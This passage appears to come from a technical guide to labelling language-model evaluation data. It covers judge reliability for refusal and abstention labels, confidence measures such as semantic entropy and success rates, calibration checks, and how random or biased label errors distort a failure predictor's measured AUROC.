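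How a study counts borderline cases can decide its result. Jordan took the prompts that each model had refused, except the openly harmful ones, and gave each prompt to that model four more times to find the share that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that share ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how Jordan counted the responses on which two judges disagreed.

### Running the judge five times

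A judge can also label the same example differently from one run to the next. Glass and Miron ran the judge LongCat-2.0 over the whole corpus five times, once at temperature 0 and four times at 0.7. Each pass flagged 2.7 to 3.2% of the examples as noncompliant, but only 1.28% were flagged in all five. More than half of the examples flagged in any single pass were therefore left unflagged in at least one other.

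The human labels show what the votes are worth.

| Passes that flagged the example | Share of the corpus | What people found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.75% | 2.7% were noncompliant |
| One to four | 3.97% | The share rose from 55.3% (one vote) to 91.9% (four votes) |
| All five | 1.28% | 86.7% were noncompliant |

A majority vote would have been a poor way to use the five passes. When only one pass flagged an example, people sided with that pass slightly more often than with the other four. When two did, the majority was right only 39.5% of the time. Glass and Miron instead publish the vote counts, so that users can drop the split cases. Removing these from the human-labelled set raised the judge's agreement with people from 83.3% to 92.0% but shrank the set from 450 examples to 300. They note that repetition didn't improve any label and only excluded the cases on which the judge was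 unstable. Excluding those cases is useful for building clean training data, but a test set without them would have the same flaw as the XSTest comparison. A suite of 2,000 questions is small enough for people to read every split case.

Running the judge repeatedly can't expose a mistake that it makes every time. Human reviewers checked 150 responses that the judge never flagged and found 4 that were noncompliant. Because the unflagged group is very large, that rate implies about 107,000 missed cases in the corpus, compared with about 47,000 that the unanimous label catches. An estimate based on four cases is imprecise, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 40,000 to 270,000.

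DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a second judge given the same instructions, flagged only 19.5% of a sample of the examples that LongCat-2.0 had flagged five times. Most of the disagreements were about responses saying that the passage didn't contain the answer. The human annotators' rulebook counts these as noncompliant unless "not enough information" was one of the options offered, but the judges' instructions don't mention such responses. This is another reason to put the full label definition in the judge's prompt.

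### Which way judges err

Judges don't always err in the same direction. Jordan hand-labelled 100 responses, chosen mainly because they looked hard, and compared the labels with the verdicts of two judge models. The judges agreed on 89 responses. Among those, they missed 1 of the 60 that Jordan considered full or partial refusals, and wrongly labelled as refusals 7 of the 29 that Jordan considered compliant. These aren't error rates for ordinary responses, but they suggest that the judges label too many responses as refusals.

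Kirichenko and colleagues found the opposite for abstentions. They labelled 300 responses by hand, used half to refine the judge's instructions, and tested three judges on the rest. All three missed abstentions more often than they wrongly labelled other responses as abstentions. The last two columns of the table estimate each judge's results on the hypothetical suite if all 160 declined responses were abstentions. The estimates assume that about 40% of the test responses were abstentions, because the published figures are consistent with one another at roughly that share.

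| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Abstentions caught, of 160 | Other responses flagged, of 1,800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% | 133 | about 160 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% | 120 | about 60 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% | 123 | about 40 |

Kirichenko and colleagues chose the smallest judge because it was cheap and had the highest recall. That choice is reasonable for a benchmark with many abstentions. In the hypothetical suite, however, more than half of the responses this judge labelled as abstentions would not be abstentions, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4o.

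Their definition is also broader than the one used here. They count a response as an abstention if it adds a caveat about uncertainty, corrects a false assumption or gives several points of view, even if it also contains an answer. An evaluator who used their judge prompt would label many hedged answers as abstentions, even if the judge followed the prompt accurately.

### Labelling one response

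The following steps apply the specimen definition to a single response and settle some cases that it leaves open.

1. Check the provider's codes. If a filter stopped the request, record "blocked" and stop.
2. Look for an answer that a grader could compare with the key. If there is one, mark it correct or wrong. Record any warning or hedge in its own column.
3. If there is no such answer, look for a claim that no answer exists. Compare this claim with the key, and mark it correct or wrong.
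4. Otherwise, read the stated reason and choose "refused" or "abstained" as in the specimen. Count a missing tool or a request for more information as "abstained". If the response declines without a reason, use "refused" and record the reason as "none stated".
5. If none of these steps fits, return to the specimen's rules for unusable and other responses.
6. Add the "should decline" label from the question's own record. Never infer it from the response.

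Suppose the question is "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult?" and the key is 4 grams. The question is harmless and has an answer, so its "should decline" label is "no".

| Response | Did it decline? | Label | Other columns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I can't give medical advice." | Yes | Refused | Reason: policy; should have answered |
| "4 grams, but check with a pharmacist if you take other medicines." | No | Correct | Warning: yes |
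| "I'm not sure, but maybe 6 grams?" | No | Wrong | Confidence: low |
| "No official maximum has ever been published." | No | Wrong | Confidence: high |

The last response is the easiest to mislabel because it gives no dose and sounds like an admission of ignorance. Read literally, the specimen's third rule would make it an abstention, since it claims that the question has no answer. But unlike "I don't know the maximum", which describes only the model's knowledge, "no maximum has ever been published" is a claim about the world, and here it is false. A user who believed it might take a dangerous dose. The third rule therefore needs a dated amendment stating that a flat claim that no answer exists is wrong when the key contains one. The evaluator should then recheck every earlier abstention that made such a claim.

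## Labelling low confidence

The specimen definition records confidence in its own column, but no answer key can say what belongs there. A key shows that 1911 is the right year, not how sure a model was when it wrote "1911". Evaluators therefore measure one of four other quantities:

- the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer
- the confidence that the model states
- the agreement among repeated answers to the same question
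- the success rate over repeated attempts

Only the success rate uses the answer key, so the other measures can be high even when the model is wrong.

### The probability of the answer's words

A language model gives each token a probability as it writes. Multiplying these probabilities would penalise long answers, so evaluators usually take their geometric mean. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this is

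exp((log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6.

The probability a model assigns to its answer measures how predictable the wording was, which isn't quite the same as confidence in the fact. A model that always gives the right year may still divide its probability between "1911", "In 1911" and "It was 1911".

Reasoning before the answer can also make the probability of the answer's tokens a poor measure of confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", the final "C" is close to certain, however poor the reasoning was. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on trivia questions. The probability of the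 answer's tokens had an AUROC of only 0.636 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.825 for the model's stated confidence.

### Stated confidence

The evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Michael and colleagues did so with 11 models, following a preregistered analysis plan. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, average stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

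Reasoning models did much better on this task, with an average correlation of 0.94 between their stated confidence and the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. But each question included the permitted margin, which indicated how hard the case was, and most questions outside this task give no such indication.

Small reasoning models rarely state low confidence on maths problems, even when their answers are wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per problem from each of three models. All three stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence in wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as their confidence in right ones. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore label almost nothing as low-confidence. Training that rewards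 calibration doesn't fully solve this. After such training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard problem set than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports the same clustering after training with two methods of this kind.

The confidence number can also be missing. Xi and colleagues could extract a stated confidence from only 72.3% of Qwen3-14B's answers to the NQ-Open questions. The evaluator should leave the confidence label blank for the other answers. Hedging words such as "probably" are an alternative to numbers, but Yeh and colleagues note that readers infer different probabilities from the same phrase. Their method therefore represents each hedge as a distribution of perceived probabilities instead of a single value.

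### Agreement and semantic entropy

An evaluator can also ask the same question several times at a temperature above 0 and see whether the answers agree. Differently worded answers can mean the same thing, so the evaluator first groups them by meaning. A common method uses a language model to test whether two answers imply each other, and puts them in the same cluster if they do. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers in the largest cluster.

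Semantic entropy takes all the clusters into account. If the clusters contain shares q₁, q₂ and so on of the answers, it is

−(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …)

Semantic entropy is 0 when every answer has the same meaning and rises as the answers spread across different meanings. With natural logarithms, ten answers that all differ in meaning give 2.30. The table shows four possible sets of ten answers to the question about Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize. The correct answer is 1911.

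| Ten sampled answers | Largest cluster's share | Semantic entropy | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten "1911" | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Six "1911", three "1903", one "1910" | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| Six "1903", three "1911", one "1910" | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| Ten "1903" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Each measure of agreement has the same value in the first and last rows, although the model is always right in one and always wrong in the other. The measures don't distinguish the two middle rows either.

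### The success rate

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) notes that one wrong answer doesn't show whether another attempt would succeed. Repeated attempts are needed to show how often the model succeeds. Lugoloobi and colleagues define the success rate as the probability that a sampled response, after parsing, matches the answer key, and estimate it as the fraction of K attempts that match. If the key is wrong, a model that consistently answers correctly will have a success rate near 0, and further attempts won't reveal the mistake.

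Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict this rate from activations at the end of the prompt. They used 640 problems from a school mathematics competition for training, 160 for validation and 2,975 for testing. Each problem had a difficulty score based on how students had done. The two smaller models made 50 attempts at each problem, but GPT-OSS-20B made only five because it was more expensive to run. The table gives the Spearman correlation between predictions and labels, which is 1 if both rank the problems in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

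| Prediction | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student difficulty, from activations | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Model's success rate, from activations | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, from the problem's words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The probes predicted how hard problems were for students much better than they predicted the model's own success rate. Human difficulty ratings are therefore a poor substitute for success-rate labels, and a worse one for stronger models. With more reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B solved more of the problems that students found hard.

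The labels may explain part of the fall from 0.58 to 0.40. Five attempts allow only six possible rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. As the model improves, more problems get a rate of 1, which doesn't distinguish a problem it always solves from one it solves nine times in ten.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes on single outcomes, such as whether the answer at temperature 0 was correct, and concluded that these were easier to predict than success rates. Their evidence is weak because they measured the single-outcome probes by AUROC and the success-rate probes by correlation, mostly on different problem sets, and an AUROC of 0.84 can't be compared with a correlation of 0.64.

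They also report that answers at temperature 0 are generally easier to predict than majority votes over five attempts. For the smallest maths model, the average AUROC was 0.84 at temperature 0 and 0.76 for majority votes. Most of that gap comes from a test set of 30 problems, of which the model solved two at temperature 0 and five by majority vote. On the 5,000 test problems from MATH, the AUROCs were 0.837 and 0.838.

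A third label, used for programming tasks, counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The choice of rule greatly affects how hard questions are labelled. If the true success rate is 0.2, at least one of five attempts succeeds 67% of the time, but at least three succeed only 6% of the time.

### How many attempts a label needs

An estimated success rate has a standard error of

√(s(1 − s) / K)

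where s is the true rate and K the number of independent attempts. For a true rate of 0.6, this is 0.17 with 8 attempts and 0.09 with 32.

Suppose the evaluator labels a question "low confidence" when fewer than half of the attempts succeed. A question with a true rate of 0.6 should not get that label, but it will if at most 3 of 8 attempts succeed. The binomial formula gives the probability:

0.4⁸ + 8 × 0.6 × 0.4⁷ + 28 × 0.6² × 0.4⁶ + 56 × 0.6³ × 0.4⁵ = 0.174

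With 32 attempts, the corresponding probability of at most 15 successes is 0.092.

| True success rate | Correct label | Mislabelled with 8 attempts | Mislabelled with 32 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | Not low | 1.0% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.6 | Not low | 17.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.4 | Low | 40.6% | 16.5% |
| 0.2 | Low | 5.6% | Below 0.1% |

The errors are lopsided because a tie counts as "not low". At a true rate of 0.4, exactly 4 of 8 attempts succeed 23% of the time, and each of those ties gives the wrong label. An odd number of attempts avoids ties. With nine attempts, questions with true rates of 0.4 and 0.6 are each mislabelled 27% of the time.

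Most questions are not near the cut-off. In the data that Wang and colleagues built from 50 attempts per problem, 61% of responses came from problems that the model solved either every time or never. If the same share of the hypothetical suite's 2,000 questions were always or never solved, and the other 780 had true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, 8 attempts per question (16,000 responses) would mislabel about 107 questions, and 32 attempts (64,000 responses) would mislabel about 55. An evaluator could avoid many of the extra responses by making 8 attempts at every question and 24 more only at those where 2 to 6 of the first 8 succeeded.

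Xi and colleagues measured the error on real questions by making 20 attempts at each. They estimated the success rate from one or more of the first ten attempts and compared it with the rate on the other ten, after removing the sampling noise from the second rate. For the model Ministral-3-8B, the typical error fell from 0.260 with one attempt to 0.115 with five and 0.084 with ten. The last figure is close to the 0.082 that the formula predicts (0.260/√10).

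### Cut-off, discarded middle or continuous rate

A hard cut-off gives every question a label, but it puts questions with rates of 0.49 and 0.51 in opposite classes and treats 0.51 the same as 1.

Discarding questions with middling success counts removes many of the doubtful labels. With 8 attempts, the evaluator might label a question "low" for 0 to 2 successes and "not low" for 6 to 8, and drop the rest. A question with a true success rate of 0.6 would then be dropped 63% of the time and mislabelled 5% of the time. Dropping these questions can suit training data, but a test set should keep them, for the same reason that a test of a refusal detector should keep the disputed responses.

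Keeping the failure rate as a continuous target avoids both problems. The logistic loss given earlier works with fractions as well as with 0 and 1. If the model fails a question in 4 of 10 attempts, a probe that reads only the prompt has the same average loss with a single label of y = 0.4 as with ten separate labels, four of them failures.

The label for a probe that reads the finished response must also reflect whether that response was correct. To train models to state their confidence, Wang and colleagues average the question's success rate with the response's own outcome, counted as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. At a success rate of 0.6, a correct response gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. They prove that, for each question, the best single prediction is still the true success rate.

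The more accurate label is not always the better one to train on. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned models to state a confidence, using either the success rate over 20 attempts or the score of a linear probe as the target. The success rate was the more accurate label, but training on it produced worse calibration on new kinds of question. For Qwen3-14B, the expected calibration error on these questions was 0.227 after training on success rates and 0.113 after training on probe scores. They suggest that success rates partly reflect variation that the model's activations don't encode, so the trained model can only memorise it. Their experiments support this explanation but don't prove it. Test labels should still come from success rates, because testing against probe scores would only measure agreement with another predictor.

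The best record is the pair of counts, such as 5 successes in 8 attempts, because anyone can later use them to calculate a rate, assign a band or apply a cut-off.

### Errors that the model repeats every time

A model can give the same wrong answer on every attempt. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They first generate an answer at temperature 0. If it is wrong, they sample 15 more at temperature 0.5. They label the error self-consistent if all 16 answers have the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise.

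They counted both kinds of error on science and trivia questions, using Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors are therefore a larger share of the errors a failure predictor has to find in larger models.

They then tested four kinds of detector on four models and the same two question sets. Each detector had to separate correct answers from errors of one kind. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and question set.

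| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, tested on the question set it was trained on | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, tested on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

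Semantic entropy fails by definition, because the test selects errors on which the samples agree. Its AUROC can even fall below 0.5, since the samples for some correct answers vary a little. The probe results are more informative. The probes still detected many self-consistent errors, but in every combination they detected them less well than inconsistent ones.

Xi and colleagues found similar errors in answers to multiple-choice questions. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer under four different orderings of the options, every measure of confidence they tested stayed between 0.65 and 0.89, and their probe averaged 0.67.

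A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues gave each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined that probe's score with the original probe's. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

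In the suite, a self-consistent error has a success rate near 0 and an agreement of 1. Calling it "low confidence" would be misleading, because nothing in the model's answers suggests doubt. The evaluator should keep agreement and success rate in separate columns and report the predictor's AUROC on self-consistent errors on its own. Otherwise, good results on inconsistent errors, which are easier to predict, can hide poor results on self-consistent ones.

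### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

Answers can also vary because the question has more than one meaning. The carriage ride problem has two defensible answers, $75 and $105. A model that could solve either version might give each answer half the time. Its semantic entropy would be 0.69 and its success rate 0.5, the same as for a model guessing between two dates.

In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the two cases data uncertainty, where the question is ambiguous or lacks information, and model uncertainty, where the question has one answer but this model can't find it. The distinction is useful because a system should ask the user to clarify in the first case and might search the web in the second.

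The benchmark contains more than 3,500 questions from six datasets. The label for data uncertainty is fixed in advance and applies to questions that people verified as unanswerable and to maths problems with a necessary condition removed. The label for model uncertainty depends on the model being tested and applies to any answerable question that it fails to answer correctly. Each model is prompted to give either an answer or the kind of uncertainty that prevents one.

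The 18 models were usually better at recognising defective questions (data uncertainty) than their own limits (model uncertainty). On questions that need factual knowledge, Qwen3-8B without reasoning scored 69.8 out of 100 for data uncertainty and 4.0 for model uncertainty. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, adjusted for the different sizes of the two groups. Reasoning sometimes made models much worse at identifying the source of their uncertainty. On maths questions, it raised the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 78.9% to 80.0% but lowered its score for model uncertainty from 84.8 to 0.0.

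Models made mistakes in both directions when judging whether the question or their own ability was at fault. In one problem, Marissa makes 3/4 as many pounds of chocolate in an hour as Ruiz makes in two hours, but neither amount is given. Models often introduced symbols for the unknown amounts and then blamed their own inability to work them out. Another question asked for the wording of a joke removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day. It has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague.

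A weakness of the model uncertainty score is that a model always gets credit for responding "Model Uncertain" to an answerable question, even if it would have answered correctly if required to answer. This seems to happen, since models answered more of the factual questions correctly when the prompt didn't let them abstain.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) repeated questions on which models had chosen an "Unknown" option, this time without that option. The models answered about 66% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Yet when asked for a reason, they attributed their abstention to the question in 94.6 to 100% of cases.

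A model's own explanation is therefore not a reliable label for the source of its uncertainty. That label should come from the question's record, like the "should decline" label. If a model's sampled answers to a question split between two options, a person should check whether both are defensible. They can then add the missing detail, such as "each later hour costs $30", and sample again. If the answers then agree, the wording caused the split. Ren and colleagues leave out questions that are both ambiguous and too hard for the model, so a suite that includes them needs separate columns for ambiguity and difficulty.

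### Checking a confidence label

A confidence label is useful only if it matches how often the model is right, so the evaluator should test its calibration on held-out questions. Suppose the hypothetical model states a confidence with each of 360 held-out answers, 280 of them correct, and the evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence. Michael and colleagues used ten equal-width bins plus one for a confidence of exactly 1. This smaller table also has a bin for exactly 1.

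| Stated confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.70 | 20 | 0.55 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | 100 | 0.80 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 200 | 0.95 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Exactly 1 | 40 | 1.00 | 39 | 0.975 | 0.025 |

The expected calibration error is (20 × 0 + 100 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.15 + 40 × 0.025) / 360, or about 0.11. Half of the 80 wrong answers have a stated confidence of 0.90 to 0.99. If the evaluator labelled answers with a stated confidence below 0.70 as low-confidence, the label would cover only 9 of the 80 wrong answers. The lowest bin has only 20 answers, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, even though its measured calibration error is 0.

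The evaluator should report AUROC as well as calibration error. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can get a calibration error of zero by always stating its overall accuracy. In this example it would give a confidence of 0.78 every time, which would carry no information about which answers were wrong. The two measures can also favour different methods. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared more than ten ways of estimating confidence in reasoning models, one had the best average AUROC (0.672) and another had the lowest calibration error (0.148).

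The held-out questions should also include every kind of question the label will be used for. Xi and colleagues rescaled Qwen3-14B's stated confidence to fit trivia questions, which lowered its calibration error on held-out trivia from 0.178 to 0.013. With the same rescaling, its calibration error on three other sets of factual questions averaged 0.274.

Success-rate labels need a similar check, using new attempts at the same questions. Chance makes the highest estimates too high and the lowest too low. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model would succeed in only 90% of new attempts at questions it got right 8 times out of 8, and in 10% of new attempts at questions it got wrong all 8 times.

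## How label errors distort a probe's measured score

An evaluator computes a probe's AUROC from the recorded labels, so wrong labels change the score even though the probe's output stays the same. The size of the change depends on the false-failure share α, which is the fraction of recorded failures that were actually successes, and the missed-failure share β, which is the fraction of recorded successes that were actually failures. It also depends on which responses are mislabelled. Random errors pull every score towards 0.5. Errors that correlate with a property of the response, such as its length, can raise one predictor's score and lower another's.

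### The AUROC under random errors

AUROC compares randomly chosen failures with randomly chosen successes. When labels are noisy, the evaluator chooses from recorded failures and recorded successes instead. Each label in a pair can be right or wrong, so there are four kinds of pair. Let A be the true AUROC.

| The recorded failure is really | The recorded success is really | Frequency | Chance that the recorded failure scores higher |
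| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A failure | A success | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
| A failure | A failure | (1 − α)β | 1/2 |
| A success | A success | α(1 − β) | 1/2 |
| A success | A failure | αβ | 1 − A |

The last column assumes that the errors are random given the true outcome. Correct answers that the grader wrongly failed then have the same spread of scores as other correct answers, and missed failures have the same spread as other failures. Multiplying each frequency by its chance and adding the four results gives

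measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) × A + (α + β) / 2

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this for any scoring method, provided that α + β is below 1. When α + β equals 1, the two recorded classes contain the same mix of failures and successes, so every method scores 0.5.

Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.85 on both hypothetical models, β is 0, and wrong keys produce the α values of 9.5% and 54% calculated earlier.

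| | Hypothetical model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False-failure share (α) | 9.5% | 54% |
| True AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Measured AUROC | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Measured AUROC of a perfect predictor | 0.95 | 0.73 |

For the stronger model, the calculation is 0.46 × 0.85 + 0.27 = 0.66. Someone who saw only the measured scores would probably conclude that the stronger model's failures are harder to predict, even though the probe is equally good on both models. So label errors may explain a low AUROC. The evaluator can also use the last row to check assumptions about the label errors. If any predictor scores clearly above 0.73 on the stronger model, the errors are either fewer than the evaluator thought or not random.

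### What random errors preserve

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides of the formula gives a simpler version:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (A − 0.5)

Random label errors shrink every predictor's margin over chance by the same factor, so the predictors' ranking doesn't change. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, call label noise a "quality-dependent compressor" because the best predictors lose the most. On a test set with equal numbers of failures and successes, 10% random errors lower a perfect predictor's score to 0.90 but leave one that is no better than chance at 0.5.

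The measured AUROC in this case is biased in the usual statistical sense. Its expected value is below the true AUROC for any predictor better than chance, and a larger test set doesn't close the gap. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) calls it "noisy but unbiased", which is right only in the sense that random errors favour no method over another. The paper's appendix describes the estimate as biased toward 0.5 and derives a formula equivalent to that of Menon and colleagues.

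Label errors also preserve the ranking of predictors only on average. If two predictors have true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.80, label errors shrink the measured gap between them on the stronger model from 0.05 to 0.023. A 20% test set would contain about 20 recorded failures, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.07. Testing both predictors on the same responses cancels some of that error, but the worse predictor could still easily score higher.

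An evaluator who knows α and β can invert the formula to estimate the true AUROC, but this works poorly when α is large. If reviewers estimate that the stronger model's α is between 45% and 63%, a measured AUROC of 0.66 could mean a true AUROC anywhere from 0.79 to 0.93. There are only about 98 recorded failures, so it is better to have people read them all and correct the labels.

Other measures can change the order of methods even when the label errors are random. The stronger model fails on 2.5% of its answers, but the noisy labels mark 5.4% as failures. A predictor that always gives a failure probability of 2.5% is perfectly calibrated, yet on these labels it scores worse than one that always gives 5.4%. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the probabilities given by two judges, JEV and GPT-6, on 240 answers. JEV had the better Brier score and expected calibration error on the supplied labels,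 but GPT-6 did better on both measures after human reviewers replaced 28 of the labels. The reviewers were members of the research team, and their review was not a random audit.

### Flip rates are different from α and β

Many papers describe noise by a flip rate, the probability that a label is wrong given the true outcome. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give this formula for a flip rate of p:

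measured AUROC = (1 − 2p) × A + p

It matches the formula of Menon and colleagues only when failures and successes are equally common, because α and β then both equal p. When failures are rare, the same flip rate distorts the measured AUROC much more. Suppose 10% of all labels flip at random and the true AUROC is 0.85.

| | Equal classes | Hypothetical model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
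| Share of answers truly wrong | 50% | 22.2% | 2.5% |
| α | 10% | 28% | 81% |
| β | 10% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Measured AUROC | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

For the stronger model, a 10% flip rate mislabels about 176 of the 1,755 correct answers as failures, while only about 40 real failures keep their label. An evaluator who used the equal-class formula with that flip rate would expect a score of 0.78 and might wrongly blame the probe for the score of 0.56.

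### When the grader and the predictor share a bias

Label errors that aren't random can distort the score more. Amit and colleagues derive a worst-case limit for a balanced test set. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the errors fall where they affect the score most, they can shift a predictor's measured AUROC by up to 0.2, even if its true AUROC is 0.5.

Santilli and colleagues show how a milder version of this arises in ordinary evaluations. They call it mutual bias, meaning that the grader's errors and the predictor's scores depend on the same property of the response. Their main example is length. The simplest uncertainty score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, so it rates long answers as less certain. ROUGE-L also tends to mark long answers wrong, so the score gets credit for flagging correct answers that were mislabeled as failures.

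To measure the effect, they had four models of about 7 billion parameters answer questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, each in a single brief sentence. They marked the answers with seven graders:

- three word-overlap scores (ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and the score used with SQuAD)
- two scores that compare vectors computed from the texts (BERTScore and SentenceBERT)
- two judges (AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with a written prompt)

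They then used each grader's labels to compute the AUROC of eight uncertainty methods, including sequence probability, perplexity, semantic entropy and linear probes. They also scored two baselines that used only the answer's length, in tokens or characters.

Changing the grader changed the ranking of the methods. The length baselines were competitive under the word-overlap and vector graders but came last under the judges. To check the graders, Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B, 150 from each dataset except SQuAD. The two judges agreed best with the human labels, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that measures only how many of the key's words appear in the answer, and so doesn't penalise length. The ranking was more stable across these three graders than across the others, so grader errors probably explain much of the length baselines' success.

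The human check covers only short answers from one model, so it doesn't show that judge models are free of length bias on longer responses. The paper recommends checking any judge against people before using it on a new task.

Their proof uses the same four kinds of pair as the table above. When the grader's errors are correlated with the predictor's scores, some of the chances in the last column no longer hold. Suppose the correct answers that the grader wrongly fails tend to have high failure scores. In a pair of two correct answers, the recorded failure then scores higher more than half the time. The chances in the first and last rows also rise, while the chance for a pair of two real failures stays at 1/2. These chances rise by different amounts for different predictors, so the order of the methods can change. If the wrongly failed answers tend to have low scores instead, the same three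 chances fall.

Label errors in a predictor's favour give it a higher measured AUROC than the same number of random errors would. But random errors lower the measured AUROC, so the value with favourable errors can still be at or below the true one. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that favourable errors always push the measured AUROC above the true one. A perfect predictor, for instance, already has a true AUROC of 1, the maximum. The paper's point about rankings still holds, because these errors can raise one method's score without raising another's.

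Santilli and colleagues suggest other properties that could have the same effect. Rare words may make a model less certain and also reduce its answer's overlap with the reference answer. Using one language model as both judge and predictor could also make the judge's errors coincide with the predictor's.

Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, found a bias of this kind that was unrelated to length. A semantic cache reuses a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. The benchmark labeled a reuse as wrong if the two questions belonged to different groups, even when they differed only in word order. Based on a blind human check, they estimate that 81 to 88% of the "wrong" reuses among the most similar pairs were fine. Rejecting near-duplicates therefore improved a system's score. One setting that did this had appeared to serve 5.18 percentage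 points more requests from the cache than a simple threshold with the same error rate. With corrected labels it served 1.24 points fewer, and they withdrew the conclusion. The human check relied on a single annotator.

### An example where length beats a real predictor

Suppose half of the hypothetical model's correct answers and half of its wrong answers are long. Length then carries no information about correctness. The grader accepts every short correct answer, but it rejects 400 of the 700 long correct answers along with every wrong one.

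| Answers | Number | Recorded as failures | Recorded as successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short and correct | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Long and correct | 700 | 400 | 300 |
| Short and wrong | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Long and wrong | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,800 | 800 | 1,000 |

A predictor that gives long answers a high failure score and short answers a low one has a true AUROC of 0.5. On the recorded labels, 75% of the failures are long, compared with 30% of the successes. Among pairs of one recorded failure and one recorded success, only the failure is long in 0.75 × 0.70, or 52.5%. Both answers are long or both are short in another 40%, and these ties count as half. The measured AUROC is therefore 0.525 + 0.20 = 0.725.

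Suppose a useful predictor has a true AUROC of 0.85 and its scores don't depend on length. The label errors are then random relative to its scores. Half of the recorded failures are false, so its measured AUROC is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.675. The useless predictor scores 0.05 higher, and a larger test set would only make this wrong result look more certain.

### Scoring a length-only baseline

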